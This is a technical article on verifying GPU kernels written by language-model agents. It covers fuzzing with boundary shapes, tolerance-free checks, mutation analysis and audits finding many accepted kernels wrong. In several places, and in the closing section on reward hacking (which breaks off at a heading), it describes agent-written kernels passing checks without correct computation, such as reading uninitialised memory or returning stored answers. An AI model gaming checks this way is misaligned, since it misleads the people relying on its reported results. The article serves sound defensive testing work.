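| Lengths such as 1, 3 or 1,025 | The kernel mishandles or skips a partly filled last block | Benchmark sizes are usually multiples of the block size |
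| The same values in fp16 or bf16 | Overflow, or a sum kept in too few bits | The benchmark tests one format |
| Values in the hundreds | Softmax without subtraction of the largest entry | Small exponentials do not overflow |
| Only negative values | A missing ReLU, or a search for the maximum that starts at 0 instead of −∞ | Every input is positive |
| Tiny negative values | A threshold slightly away from zero | Few or no entries fall in the gap |
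| One huge value in the last position | A loop that stops one entry early | One ordinary term among hundreds barely changes the result |
| Heavy-tailed values, or a few very large channels | A sum in too low a precision, which loses small terms next to large ones | All the terms have similar sizes |
| Nearly constant rows | A missing or misplaced ε in a normalisation | The variance is much larger than ε |
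| Repeated values | The wrong choice between equal maxima | Random values almost never tie |
| Blocks of high values next to blocks of low ones | A missing barrier between threads | Old and new partial results are nearly equal |
| NaN and infinity at known positions | Special values that turn into ordinary numbers | Every input is finite |
| Transposed or sliced tensors | A kernel that ignores how the tensor lies in memory | Every tensor is contiguous |

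One large input value can expose a fault in an average-pooling kernel. Suppose each output is the mean of an 11 × 11 window, and a faulty kernel leaves out the last of the 121 entries but still divides by 121. If the inputs are below 1, the error is below 1/121, or 0.0083. KernelBench's original absolute tolerance was 0.01, so such inputs could never expose the fault. If the last entry is 100 and the others average 0.5, the correct output is about 1.32 and the faulty kernel returns about 0.50, so the check easily catches the fault.

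Memory layout needs its own tests. A 2 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is usually stored in memory as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Transposing it in PyTorch leaves the numbers in place and changes only the *strides*, the step sizes for moving along each dimension. The rows are now (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but a kernel that ignores the strides reads (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Unsloth's RMSNorm had this kind of bug for gradients with unusual strides. When Shi replayed the bug, numoracle detected it on 440 of 560 inputs. If the contract allows only contiguous tensors, as the softmax contract does, the harness should check that the kernel raises an error for any other layout.

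Ordinary random inputs are still necessary. Du and colleagues found 90 mutants that only dense random inputs exposed. If most of a tensor is zero, a kernel that reads from the wrong position often gets another zero, so the output doesn't change. Du and colleagues recommend one dense random input plus one or two aimed at particular faults.

Harsh inputs can also make correct kernels fail, for example when large terms of opposite signs nearly cancel. Du and colleagues therefore use large values of a single sign and discard any input on which a known correct kernel fails. A newly invented operation has no known correct kernel, but its owner can run the reference in the precision the contract permits and compare the result with a float64 run. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, the input can't be used to judge a candidate at that tolerance.

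Rescaling ordinary inputs is easy but catches only some faults. The hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified* (Du and colleagues, 2026) multiply each task's inputs by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes a missing ReLU. Multiplying by 3 helps expose an RMSNorm that omits the square root. In a long row of standard normal numbers, the mean square and its root are both close to 1, so the mistake barely affects the output. Multiplying by 3 raises the mean square to about 9, which makes the faulty outputs about a third of what they should be. But the input shapes stay the same, so rescaling can't expose a fault in a partly filled block.

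### Valid shapes from a stored seed

A fuzzer automatically generates many varied test inputs. For kernels, it has to choose shapes that fit together. A matrix product, for example, needs one matrix of shape M × K and another of shape K × N. If a fuzzer picked each of the four lengths independently at random from the same five values, the inner lengths would match only one time in five.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) solves this with a schema for each operation. The schema for a matrix product lists candidate lengths for three dimensions, M, K and N, and defines the inputs as [M, K] and [K, N]. The fuzzer picks one length per dimension and builds both matrices from those lengths, so every shape is valid. A typical list is 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, which mixes awkward lengths with a regular one. With five candidates per dimension, a matrix product has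 125 possible shapes.

The fuzzer derives all its random choices from one master seed, so it can generate the same cases again. The system also stores the complete inputs for each failure, which keeps them available if the generator's code changes and the seed no longer reproduces them. A replay script reruns the kernel on the stored inputs and checks that the verdict is the same. The system can also shrink a failing case, which makes the fault easier to find. It reduced a failing case for a faulty softmax to a single row of three fp16 numbers.

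How the harness sets the seed affects how easily a failure can be reproduced. When Shah and Shrestha run their verifier directly, it resets the seed before each test and mixes in the test's name, so a test gets the same inputs even when run alone. In their large audit, they set one seed per worker process and ran the tests in a fixed order. Those verdicts are repeatable only if the tests run in the same order again, so resetting the seed before each test is better for tracing a single failure.

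### Softmax with the wrong padding

The faulty softmax is an example of a kernel whose bug depends on the input's shape. Triton kernels process data in blocks whose length is a power of two, so a row of three entries goes in a block of four, and the kernel has to fill the fourth position. It should use −∞, because e^−∞ is 0 and adds nothing to the sum, but the faulty kernel uses 0.

For the row 1, 2, 3, the softmax kernel subtracts the largest entry, 3, which leaves −2, −1 and 0. Their exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 1, which sum to 1.503. The faulty kernel also includes the padding of 0 in its sum. The padding becomes −3 after the subtraction, and its exponential is 0.050, so the kernel divides by 1.553 instead of 1.503 and every output is 3.2% too small.

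The size of the error depends on the input values. The three rows below differ only by a constant, so each has the same correct output of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

| Row | Outputs of the faulty kernel | Largest error | Sum of the faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 | 0.021 | 0.968 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.00005 | 0.99992 |
| −3, −2, −1 | 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 | 0.428 | 0.356 |

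Sarkar's tests used a hand-picked tolerance of 0.02 for fp16 softmax. The first row slightly exceeds it, the second is well within it, and the third far exceeds it.

In *The Correctness Illusion*, this kernel failed 13 of 30 cases with mixed shapes, none of 10 with regular shapes, and 6 of 10 with boundary shapes. The regular lengths were powers of two, which need no padding. The other four boundary cases probably passed for two reasons. A row of length 1 fills a block of length 1, so it needs no padding either. At a tolerance of 0.02, the check also misses the fault in any row of length 3 whose largest entry is above about 4, which is common when values range from −10 to 10.

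A better test combines negative values with a row length that doesn't divide evenly into blocks. If all three entries are negative, the padding gets more weight than any of them, and the faulty outputs sum to less than 0.75. KernelBench's softmax task has no negative inputs, and its rows divide evenly into blocks of 1,024.

Real libraries have had similar bugs. Unsloth's cross-entropy kernel can apply a soft cap, which squeezes all scores into a fixed range. This turns a padding value of −∞ into a finite number, so the kernel must restore the padding afterwards. An earlier version did not. In Shi's replay, numoracle detected the bug on all 120 inputs that used the cap.

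### How strong is the evidence of an illusion?

*The Correctness Illusion*, from June 2026, covers more than softmax. Sarkar assembled 24 small kernels, 15 of them correct and nine with a deliberate fault of a kind that language models make. The faults include a GELU without its factor of one half, an RMSNorm without its square root, and a matrix product that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. The fuzzer compared each kernel with a float64 reference, using an absolute tolerance for each operation and format. Every faulty kernel failed at least one case, and every correct kernel passed all of them. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of flash attention, ran the 26 kernels on five types of GPU, and got the same verdicts on each.

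Another column in the results table lists all nine faulty kernels as passing an ordinary benchmark test with one fixed shape. This is the basis for calling their correctness an illusion, but Sarkar does not give the test's inputs, its tolerance or any record of a run.

Some of these passes are hard to believe. Without the factor of one half, GELU returns twice the correct value. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, while KernelBench's original tolerance allows an error of about 0.02. The next table gives estimated results, based on the definitions, for that check on KernelBench's own inputs. It covers eight of the nine faults and omits the attention kernel without its scaling factor, because that result depends on the sizes chosen.

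| Fault | Likely verdict at 10^-2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GELU without one half | fail | Outputs double |
| SiLU with sigmoid(2x) instead of sigmoid(x) | fail | The output for x = 0.5 is 0.37 instead of 0.31 |
| RMSNorm without the square root | fail | Outputs are about 1.7 times too large |
| Matrix product that overwrites its total | fail | Most of the products are missing |
| Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.01 | pass | The slope applies only to negative inputs |
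| L2 normalisation without the square root | pass | Correct outputs are below the tolerance |
| Two softmax kernels with padding faults | pass | The rows fill their blocks exactly |

By this estimate, an ordinary benchmark would miss about half of the faults rather than all. Sarkar's own follow-up study also contradicts the column. It reports that any input reveals the faults in GELU, SiLU, RMSNorm, L2 normalisation and leaky ReLU, and that even the strategy that used only regular shapes caught them every time.

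The other results also have limits. Sarkar wrote the faulty kernels, so catching nine of nine does not show how often models make such mistakes or how many of the models' real mistakes the fuzzer would find. The correct kernels had little chance of failing, because some of the tolerances were hundreds of times looser than the kernels' errors required. Testing on five GPUs adds little evidence about catching gross faults such as a missing factor, which should look the same on any hardware. Four of the 26 entries are NumPy programs that stand in for GPU kernels.

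In the larger study by Du and colleagues, KernelBench's original check missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but 22.9% of the faults at the boundaries of loops and blocks. These results support the narrower conclusion that varying the shapes is worthwhile, even though an ordinary check catches most wrong formulas.

### Seven ways to choose inputs

In the follow-up study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar (2026) measured the effect of the inputs separately by running seven input-generation strategies on the same 26 kernels. Each strategy had eight cases per kernel, and the tolerances stayed the same throughout.

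| Strategy | Faulty runs rejected | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, tiny, large, infinite and NaN values | 99% | 94% |
| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Boundary lengths 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed lengths, fp32 only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed lengths, fp16 only | 74% | 2% |
| Mixed lengths, both formats | 71% | 0% |
| Regular lengths 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |

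The 99% in the first row is not evidence of good detection, because the checker failed nearly every kernel, right or wrong. It rejected every output that contained a NaN, even when the reference had a NaN in the same place. Sarkar acknowledges this and recommends boundary shapes as the standard test until the checker accepts matching NaNs. Du and colleagues also report 107 false rejections from a fuzzer they reconstructed from Sarkar's work. But they drew magnitudes evenly across six powers of ten, which matches none of the distributions Sarkar describes, so their result is weak evidence about Sarkar's actual fuzzer.

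Tests with boundary shapes rejected 62 of 80 faulty runs, and tests with regular shapes rejected 51. Most of that gap comes from the two softmax kernels, which passed every case with regular shapes. But small shapes hide other faults. The attention kernel without its scaling factor failed 25% of the boundary cases and 50% of the mixed ones. The missing factor is 1/√D, where D is the length of each query vector, so leaving it out changes nothing when D = 1. A matrix product that overwrites its total instead of adding to it is also correct when K = 1, because there is only one product to add. A schema therefore needs both long and short lengths. Eight runs per kernel are too few to rank strategies that differ by a few points.

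Neither of Sarkar's studies tested memory layouts. The fuzzer varied the tensors' strides, but the software made the tensors contiguous again before passing them to the kernels.

### Checks that need no tolerance

Comparing bytes or positions can detect some faults without a threshold. These checks still work when the outputs are so small that wrong values could fall within the tolerance.

#### Repeated runs

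If the contract requires repeatable results, the harness can run the kernel several times on the same input and compare the output bits. *Case Study* (2026), from Wafer, a company whose agents write kernels, describes a case where this check mattered. An agent had fused a matrix product, dropout and softmax into one kernel for an AMD GPU, with a reported speedup of 104.89×. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of the fast memory that threads share, 256 more than the hardware has, and so used uninitialised memory. Its output still passed at a tolerance of 10^-3, because a softmax over 16,384 entries has outputs of about 6 × 10^-5.

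The engineers investigated only because the speedup looked implausible. The existing safeguards ran the kernel several times to check its timing but discarded the outputs. Comparing those outputs bit by bit exposed the fault, because the contents of the uninitialised memory changed between runs. Wafer also clears cached memory between runs, so that leftover data is less likely to make the outputs match by accident.

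This check cannot catch a kernel that returns the same wrong answer every time. It can also miss rare interference between threads. If interference spoils one run in ten, five runs will all be clean 59% of the time. For an operation that draws random numbers, the harness must reset the seed before each run.

#### Shared output buffers

A kernel that returns the same storage on every call can pass a repeatability check even when its outputs differ. If the harness keeps the returned tensors without copying them, they all refer to the same memory, so the check compares that memory with itself. The harness should copy each output before the next call, then call the kernel on a different input and check that the earlier returned tensor still matches its copy.

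#### NaN and infinity

Matching NaNs and infinities by position and sign, as Shah and Shrestha do, catches faults in ordinary code. CUDA kernels often compute ReLU with `fmaxf(x, 0.0f)`, which returns the larger argument but ignores NaN. It returns 0 when x is NaN, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. No numerical tolerance applies to a difference between 0 and NaN, so the harness has to compare the positions of NaNs.

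#### Unmodified inputs and other memory

Comparing the inputs with a saved copy shows whether a kernel has modified them, but a faulty kernel can also write to memory outside its inputs and outputs. *Racer* (2026) points out that a test compares only the tensors a kernel declares, but the kernel can write to any address it computes. Some of the mutants in Du and colleagues' work wrote past the end of a tensor into unused memory, where comparing outputs could not detect the error. A memory checker, which monitors each access while the kernel runs, can catch such writes. The harness can also surround each tensor with known values and check them afterwards, though this detects only writes that land nearby.

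#### Rows that sum to one

Checking that softmax rows sum to one needs no reference values, only a small allowance for rounding, which can be much tighter than a typical tolerance. For the row 7, 8, 9, the softmax with wrong padding had a largest error of 0.00005, far below the tolerance of 0.02, but its outputs sum to 0.99992. A correct fp32 softmax of three entries sums to one within about a millionth, so this check would expose the fault. Storing the outputs in fp16 can change the sum by about 0.0005, which would hide the fault.

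### Twelve gates

Shah and Shrestha combine many of these ideas in a verifier with 12 tests, which they call gates. The table groups the gates by what they compare.

| Comparison | Gate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Output values with the reference | CMP-01 | Random values, zeros, values around 10^6 and 10^-6, subnormal numbers, long sequences |
| | CMP-03 | Other batch sizes, lengths and widths |
| | PRC-01 | Inputs in fp32, fp16 and bf16 |
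| | PRC-02 | fp16 inputs with a sum that needs an fp32 running total |
| | ORD-01 | A reordered sum, which must stay within a derived bound |
| | ORD-03 | An input built to expose a bad order of addition |
| Gradients with finite differences | CMP-02 | Small changes to the inputs, to see whether the output changes as the gradient predicts |
| Special values with the reference | EXC-01 | NaN and infinity at known positions |
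| | EXC-02 | Subnormal numbers, which some kernels replace with zero |
| Outputs with the kernel's own earlier outputs | ORD-02 | Five runs, which must match in every byte and not share storage |
| Use of the hardware with its limits | RES-01 | Whether the output is on the same device as the input |
| | RES-02 | Whether the compiled kernel fits the available registers and memory |

Six gates compare values with the reference, so they depend on a tolerance. ORD-03 has the smallest margin, because its threshold is 0.001 and the smallest error from a wrong kernel in calibration was 0.0013. ORD-02 doesn't need a reference. A gate like RES-02 could have rejected Wafer's kernel before the kernel ran.

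PRC-02 shows that input length matters even in a precision test. An fp16 running total of ones stops growing at 2,048, and a bf16 total stops at 256. A sum of 1,000 ones is exact in fp16, so it would not expose a kernel that keeps its total in fp16. In Shah and Shrestha's calibration, a kernel with an fp16 total exceeded the threshold only for sums of 2,048 terms or more.

Several rules help prevent correct kernels from failing. Where the kernel and the reference have the same NaN or infinity, the gates that compare values skip that position. A kernel has to meet only the precision it declares. EXC-02 needs no tolerance, but Shah and Shrestha leave it out of their strictest count of broken kernels because many production kernels replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time.

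Generated kernels failed EXC-01 more often than any other gate. It is easy to add to an existing harness because it needs only one more input and a comparison of positions. The list has no gate for non-contiguous layouts, modified inputs or writes outside the output, so an owner who adopts the list should add those tests.

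## How is the checker itself tested, and how many accepted kernels does it find wrong?

The builder of a check has to run it on kernels known to be right and kernels known to be wrong, and report both results. With only one of these results, a check that accepts or rejects every kernel could look perfect. Sarkar's input strategy with extreme values, for example, failed nearly every kernel, right or wrong.

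Veit requires this for every contract and calls it three-state calibration. The contract's owner needs a *baseline* kernel that fails even a casual test, a *good* kernel that meets the contract, and a *bad* kernel that passes casual tests but breaks the contract. For FlashAttention-3's accuracy contract, the bad kernel has an undocumented change: it computes its softmax in fp16 instead of fp32. Its errors exceed the tolerance only when the products of queries and keys are large. If the test procedure gives the same result for the good and bad kernels, either the contract is wrong or the procedure is too weak.

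For the softmax contract, the baseline could return zeros, and the bad kernel could skip subtracting the row's largest entry. The bad kernel passes on ordinary normal draws but overflows on the draws with 100 added. If the owner had forgotten those draws, calibration would have shown that they were missing before any agent submitted a kernel. KernelBench's check on its own softmax task passes even the baseline of zeros.

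Veit calls a test with one bad kernel the minimum evidence that a contract means something in practice, since one such kernel tests for only one fault. Shah and Shrestha tested their verifier on 19 deliberately broken kernels, each built around one trick. One returns its input, and another returns a stored answer. Others add in fp16, work at only one shape, turn an infinity into a finite number or silently move data to another device. An automated test confirms that the verifier rejects all 19 and accepts the correct reference. This shows that the verifier catches the faults Shah and Shrestha had in mind. It provides little evidence about false rejections, because a reference compared with itself is almost certain to pass.

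Small sets of broken kernels are also weak tests of a checker, because almost any check can catch them all. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 11 testing strategies on the ten faulty and 16 correct kernels that Sarkar had assembled. Every strategy, even five random draws at a tolerance of 10^-2, caught all ten faults. The strategies differed only on the correct kernels. Seven strategies, including the five random draws, flagged none of them, while the most thorough suite flagged seven of the 16. Those flags came from fp32 inputs near overflow, and Li and colleagues could not determine whether the kernels or the inputs were at fault.

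### Thousands of small faults

Mutation analysis tests a checker on many broken kernels generated by rule, rather than on a handful. Software testers have used the method since the 1970s. They make many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and score the tests by the share of these mutants they reject. Shi used 124 mutants to evaluate numoracle, and Du and colleagues used 10,303 to evaluate KernelBench's check.

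The test required source code that could be modified, but the PyTorch operators in KernelBench's references ultimately call closed libraries. A language model therefore wrote plain CUDA versions for 188 problems, and an automatic comparison with the reference filtered out incorrect ones, such as an L1 normalisation that divided by the sum instead of the mean. Each of 124 rules then changed one place in the code, for example by replacing a plus with a minus, deleting a barrier or skipping the last pass of a loop.

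Of the 10,303 mutants, 1,594 did not compile and 456 duplicated another mutant or were equivalent to the original. For each of the remaining 8,253, Du and colleagues looked for a *witness*, an input on which the mutant fails and the correct kernel passes. They found one for 7,384. They left the other 869 out of the score because these mutants may be harmless or may do damage that no comparison of outputs can detect.

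KernelBench's original check missed 1,248 of the 7,384 faulty kernels, or 16.9%. It missed about 10% for the median problem, but between 40% and 73% for some transposed convolutions and reductions. The miss rate also depends on the kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants with a witness | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Row and column swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
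| Semantic | The last of several equal maxima wins | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last loop iteration skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Barrier deleted | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Sum kept in fp16 | 271 | 78.6% |

One rule, which rounds a result to fp16 when the kernel stores it, accounts for most of the misses in the last row. The check missed 169 of the rule's 183 mutants. Rounding to fp16 changes an ordinary value by at most 0.05%, far below a tolerance of 1%, so the witnesses are presumably inputs large enough to overflow fp16. Whether the mutant is faulty on ordinary inputs depends on the contract's precision plan. Without this rule, the check misses about half of the remaining 88 precision faults, and the overall miss rate falls from 16.9% to 15.0%.

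The miss rate also depends on which mutants are counted. If all 869 mutants without a witness were real faults, the check would have missed 25.7%. The range is much wider in *KernelMutate*, where Li and colleagues mutated 90 CUDA kernels that had passed an earlier check, choosing the fastest recorded for each task. Five random draws missed 77 (12.5%) of the 616 mutants shown to behave differently from the original. For another 450, they could not show whether the mutant differed from the original or was equivalent to it. Counting all 450 as faults would raise the miss rate to 49%.

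#### Comparing checks

These percentages are most useful for comparing checks on the same mutants. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench-Verified detects 8.5 percentage points more faults than the original check. Tightening the tolerance to 10^-3 contributes 4.5 of those points, and adding four rescaled input distributions contributes 4.0.

Better-chosen inputs helped more than either. Du and colleagues selected two inputs for each problem, using the record of which input exposes which mutant. These two inputs detected 98.0% of the mutants, while KernelBench's five detected 83.1%. To check for overfitting, they also chose inputs using half of each problem's mutants and tested them on the other half, where they still detected 94.8%.

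They also asked a language model to write test inputs for 1,154 mutants that KernelBench's inputs had missed. When the model was warned only that tests may overlook subtle bugs, its inputs caught 42.9% of the mutants. When it received a description of the fault families and the range of magnitudes that correct kernels can tolerate, its inputs caught 61.0%, although it also wrote more suites in that condition. When it was shown some of the altered lines of code, its inputs caught 57.3%. A general list of likely faults therefore seems at least as useful to a test writer as examples from the code.

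Whole networks are harder to check than single operations, because later layers can hide an early error. About 90% of distinct mutants survived the official inputs in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which has many normalisation layers and branches. The search for witnesses was shallower for these networks, so some of the survivors may be harmless.

#### From missed mutants to wrong kernels

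The share of accepted kernels that are wrong depends on both the check's miss rate and how many of the candidates are wrong. Suppose a check passes every correct kernel and misses 16.9% of wrong ones. If 10% of an agent's candidates are wrong, 1.8% of the accepted kernels will be wrong. If half the candidates are wrong, 14.5% of the accepted kernels will be.

The mutants may also differ from an agent's real mistakes. Du and colleagues mutated simple code that doesn't use matrix units or the complex pipelines found in fast kernels. To check roughly how realistic the mutants were, they had a language model write optimised kernels for 60 problems. Three were wrong: one did not compile, one crashed on a misaligned memory access, and one returned wrong values. The last two resemble faults in their list, but two cases are too few to show that the mutants are representative. Mutation tests also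 don't measure how many accepted kernels are wrong, which requires examining accepted kernels directly.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha did this in August 2026 with a public collection of kernels from *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 wrote the kernels in Triton for about 8,000 queries, taking five turns on each and receiving feedback on correctness and speed after every turn. Liu and colleagues collected the results as training examples for other models, so faults in the collection can pass into models trained on it.

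| Selection step | Kernels left |
|---|---|
| Released examples, each ending in a Triton kernel | 8,920 |
| Reference contains a matrix product, attention, softmax, scan, normalisation, convolution or reduction | 3,134 |
| Recorded speedup is above zero | 2,970 |
| Reference takes a floating-point tensor as input | 2,919 |
| No compiler or toolchain failure | 2,638 |

The collection has no column for correctness, so the audit treats a kernel as accepted if it has a recorded speedup. This is a reasonable proxy because Liu and colleagues measure speed only for kernels that pass their correctness check. But one example that Shah and Shrestha traced had a recorded speedup of 36×, although their own harness could not read the kernel's output.

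Ten of the 12 gates apply to these kernels, which compute no gradients and come without hardware metadata. Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) failed at least one gate or failed to run. Shah and Shrestha put more weight on the 1,043 kernels (39.5%) that failed a test involving no tolerance. The next table shows the failures for each gate. Each percentage is out of the kernels to which that gate applied, and many kernels failed several gates.

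| Gate | What went wrong | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXC-01 | NaN or infinity not passed on correctly | 868 | 34.2% |
| CMP-01 | Wrong values on varied inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| CMP-03 | Failure at a new shape | 420 | 18.1% |
| PRC-02 | No fp32 running total | 352 | 13.8% |
| ORD-01 | Error above the bound for reordered sums | 351 | 13.7% |
| PRC-01 | Failure in fp16 or bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
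| EXC-02 | Subnormal numbers handled differently | 238 | 9.3% |
| ORD-03 | Failure on an input built to upset summation | 136 | 5.3% |
| ORD-02 | Different output on repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| RES-01 | Output on the wrong device | 45 | 1.8% |

They then ran the same kernels through their copy of KernelBench's original check.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's check passes | 985 | 1,487 |
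| KernelBench's check rejects | 14 | 152 |

Of the 1,487 kernels that only the verifier rejected, 958 failed a test without a tolerance. Under KernelBench's later tolerances, 1,263 kernels still passed its check and failed the verifier, so most of the disagreement does not come from the loose tolerance of 10^-2.

The imbalance of 1,487 to 14 shows that the verifier is stricter than the loose checker, but showing that its extra rejections are right requires other evidence. Shah and Shrestha also argue from this imbalance, saying that a checker that was merely stricter would disagree with the loose one in both directions. In fact, a stricter version of a check rejects everything the looser version rejects, and more, so the two would disagree only on kernels that the stricter one rejects.

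### Four defences

Shah and Shrestha expected the objection that their verifier fails other people's kernels simply because it is too strict, and they offer four answers.

#### Known-good kernels

The verifier passed all seven of their own kernels, but six of those had also been used to set its thresholds. Even if the seven were a random sample of correct kernels, these passes would be weak evidence that the verifier rarely rejects correct ones. A verifier that rejects 35% of correct kernels would still pass seven in a row about 5% of the time.

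#### Thresholds

The test with added errors that supported the formula for long sums also covered other gates. For CMP-01, the correct kernel's error was 147 times smaller than the threshold, and the smallest error from a wrong kernel was 57 times larger than the threshold. This is good evidence that ordinary rounding does not cause the rejections, at least for the operators tested. The 39.5% figure involves no thresholds, so this evidence does not apply to it.

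#### Agreement with KernelBench's code

To show that their copy of KernelBench's check was faithful, they ran KernelBench's own code on 1,030 of the kernels. The two checks gave the same verdict on 98.5% of them. Their copy was stricter in seven of the 15 disagreements and more lenient in the other eight. About 17% of the 1,030 kernels failed, which is close to the 15.4% that fail under KernelBench's later tolerances and far from the 6.3% that fail at 10^-2, so the comparison probably used the later ones. Whichever tolerances it used, the agreement confirms the rows of the table above but does not test its columns, which show their own verifier's verdicts.

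#### Cases traced by hand

Shah and Shrestha tested their verifier most directly by auditing by hand 31 kernels that it had rejected but KernelBench's check had passed. They chose the kernels to cover every kind of failure.

| Judgement | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Broken, on a test without a tolerance | 11 |
| Broken, returns NaN for finite input | 2 |
| Broken, but the evidence rests on a threshold | 3 |
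| Real difference that matters only under a tight tolerance | 8 |
| Outside the scope of the audit | 7 |

One of the broken kernels is an RMSNorm that returns NaN when its inputs are around 10^6, even though their squares, around 10^12, are well within fp32's range.

The authors themselves judged about half of the sampled rejections to be clear faults. They chose the cases by type of failure, so the proportions cannot simply be applied to all 1,487. They also drew the sample before the final filters, which removed one of the 31 kernels, so some of the 1,487 may also be out of scope. A blind review of a random sample by outsiders would be better evidence.

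The result held when Shah and Shrestha repeated the audit on 300 kernels with an older release of PyTorch, where 68.6% of the 245 usable kernels had a violation. It also held across types of operation. The share of kernels that failed a test without a tolerance ranged from 25% for attention, which had only eight kernels, to 59% for reductions.

### How much of the 39.5% is error?

The 1,043 kernels are wrong under the current contract at any tolerance. They fail in five ways, most of which would be acceptable under some other reasonable contract.

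| Failure | Kernels | Contract under which it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| NaN or infinity not passed on correctly | 868 | Inputs are always finite |
| Different bits on repeated runs | 126 | Results need to repeat only within a tolerance |
| Kernel does not run | 62 | None, but some of these look like toolchain faults |
| Output shares memory with an earlier output | 25 | The caller copies each output before the next call |
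| CUDA error during the tests | 16 | The input that caused it lies outside the contract |

Shah and Shrestha report that 229 kernels (8.7%) remain without the NaN and infinity gate, and they describe their result as one about non-finite values. If the contract also allows small differences between runs, 103 kernels (3.9%) remain.

Besides their argument about drop-in replacements, they have a practical reason for counting the 868. While they were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model, one of its parameters drifted and produced a NaN near step 250. Their kernel passed the NaN on, so they noticed the problem and fixed it. A kernel that replaced the NaN with an ordinary number would have let training continue on corrupted data.

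This is a good reason for a training kernel's contract to require correct NaN handling. It does not show that GPT-5's kernels violated the contract they were written to meet, because the harness that gave GPT-5 feedback compared outputs on randomized inputs, and *Dr. Kernel* mentions no NaN requirement. The evidence supports saying that 39.5% of these kernels are unsafe as drop-in replacements, but not that 39.5% compute the wrong answer.

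The wider figure of 62.1% depends less on NaN, since 42.9% of the kernels still have a violation without the NaN gate. But that 42.9% includes failures at new shapes, in 16-bit formats and on inputs around 10^6, which a narrower contract could also exclude. On ordinary inputs at the original shapes, only 6.3% fail KernelBench's own test at its original tolerances. The share of the same 2,638 kernels that counts as "wrong" therefore ranges from about 6% to 62%, depending on what the contract requires.

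### Other collections

Shah and Shrestha also audited CUDA kernels generated by Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, an agent system whose public archive marks each kernel as correct or incorrect. They tested the first 214 suitable single-operation kernels marked correct. One timed out, and the other 213 all failed at least one test because they were written only for fp32. With the precision tests excluded, 43 of the 213 failed (20.2%).

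Of these, 37 failed at a new shape, nine handled subnormal numbers differently, four gave different results on repeated runs, and one returned wrong values. None failed the NaN and infinity test, which accounted for most of the failures without a tolerance in the other collection. KernelBench asks only for kernels that work at fixed shapes, so the 37 shape failures don't violate its requirements. At most 12 of the 213 kernels failed any of the other tests.

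*KernelMutate*, by Li and colleagues, found far more wrong values in the Sakana archive. It tested 227 Sakana kernels, 85 from CUDA-L1, a system that trains a model to optimise CUDA code, and 526 samples published by KernelBench's developers. Of these 838 kernels, 548 passed a test on five random inputs, with a tolerance of 10^-4 for fp32. Of those 548, 136 (24.8%) then failed on harsher fp32 inputs. Among the 71 Sakana kernels that passed the first test, 24 failed the second, about a third, whereas Shah and Shrestha had found wrong values in one of 213.

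Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the tolerance, though they also selected different kernels, and Li and colleagues included whole networks. Li and colleagues used a fixed tolerance of 10^-4 even for inputs of extreme magnitude, which can reject correct kernels. Their full suite flagged seven of Sarkar's 16 correct kernels. One of their 136 failures exceeded the tolerance at 403 of 277 million output elements, with a largest difference of 0.00023. Other failures are more serious, such as a ReLU that overwrites the negative numbers in its input.

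Another 362 of the 548 kernels failed only on fp16 or bf16 inputs, and all but three of those did not run on such inputs. Counting them would raise the failure rate from 24.8% to 90.9%. Li and colleagues keep the two groups separate because most of the publishers had never promised support for 16-bit formats.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six checkers' verdicts on 716 candidate kernels with those of its own, more detailed audit. Of the candidates that a checker accepted and the audit could decide, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the checker. These failures include forbidden library calls and misleading timings as well as wrong outputs. *KernelAudit* also measured how often the checkers reject good kernels, which few audits do. Each checker rejected between nine and 21 of the 172 candidates that passed the audit, or 5.2% to 12.2%. In a blind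 review of 120 candidates, human judgements largely agreed with the audit. The researchers built some of the candidates to fail, so the failure rates do not describe what agents normally produce.

### What the rates say about other systems

These percentages don't directly apply to other agents. The audited kernels come from a few public collections, several of them written by older models. A better model may produce fewer wrong kernels, while a longer search for speed gives more wrong ones a chance to pass. Even the two audits of the Sakana archive had very different results.

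The gaps in the checks carry over better to other systems. A kernel that passes a test on a few random inputs at one shape may also handle NaN, other shapes and repeated runs correctly, but the test gives no evidence that it does, whichever model wrote the code.

The owner of such a system can estimate how many of its accepted kernels are wrong by running a random sample of them through a stricter check whose tests all follow from the contract. Someone who does not know the stricter check's verdicts then examines a sample of both its passes and its rejections. With 300 kernels and a true failure rate of 10%, the estimate would usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of the true rate. The stricter check also has to run on kernels known to be correct, or the owner cannot tell how many of its rejections are false.

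## How do agents pass the check without doing the work, and what prevents it?

A wrong kernel can pass because the tests never reach its fault, or because the code obtains the right output or controls the verdict without doing the computation. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for earning a check's score without doing the intended work. The term doesn't imply intent, since a model may produce such code by accident and a search for fast kernels will still select it.

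### Five shortcuts and their repairs

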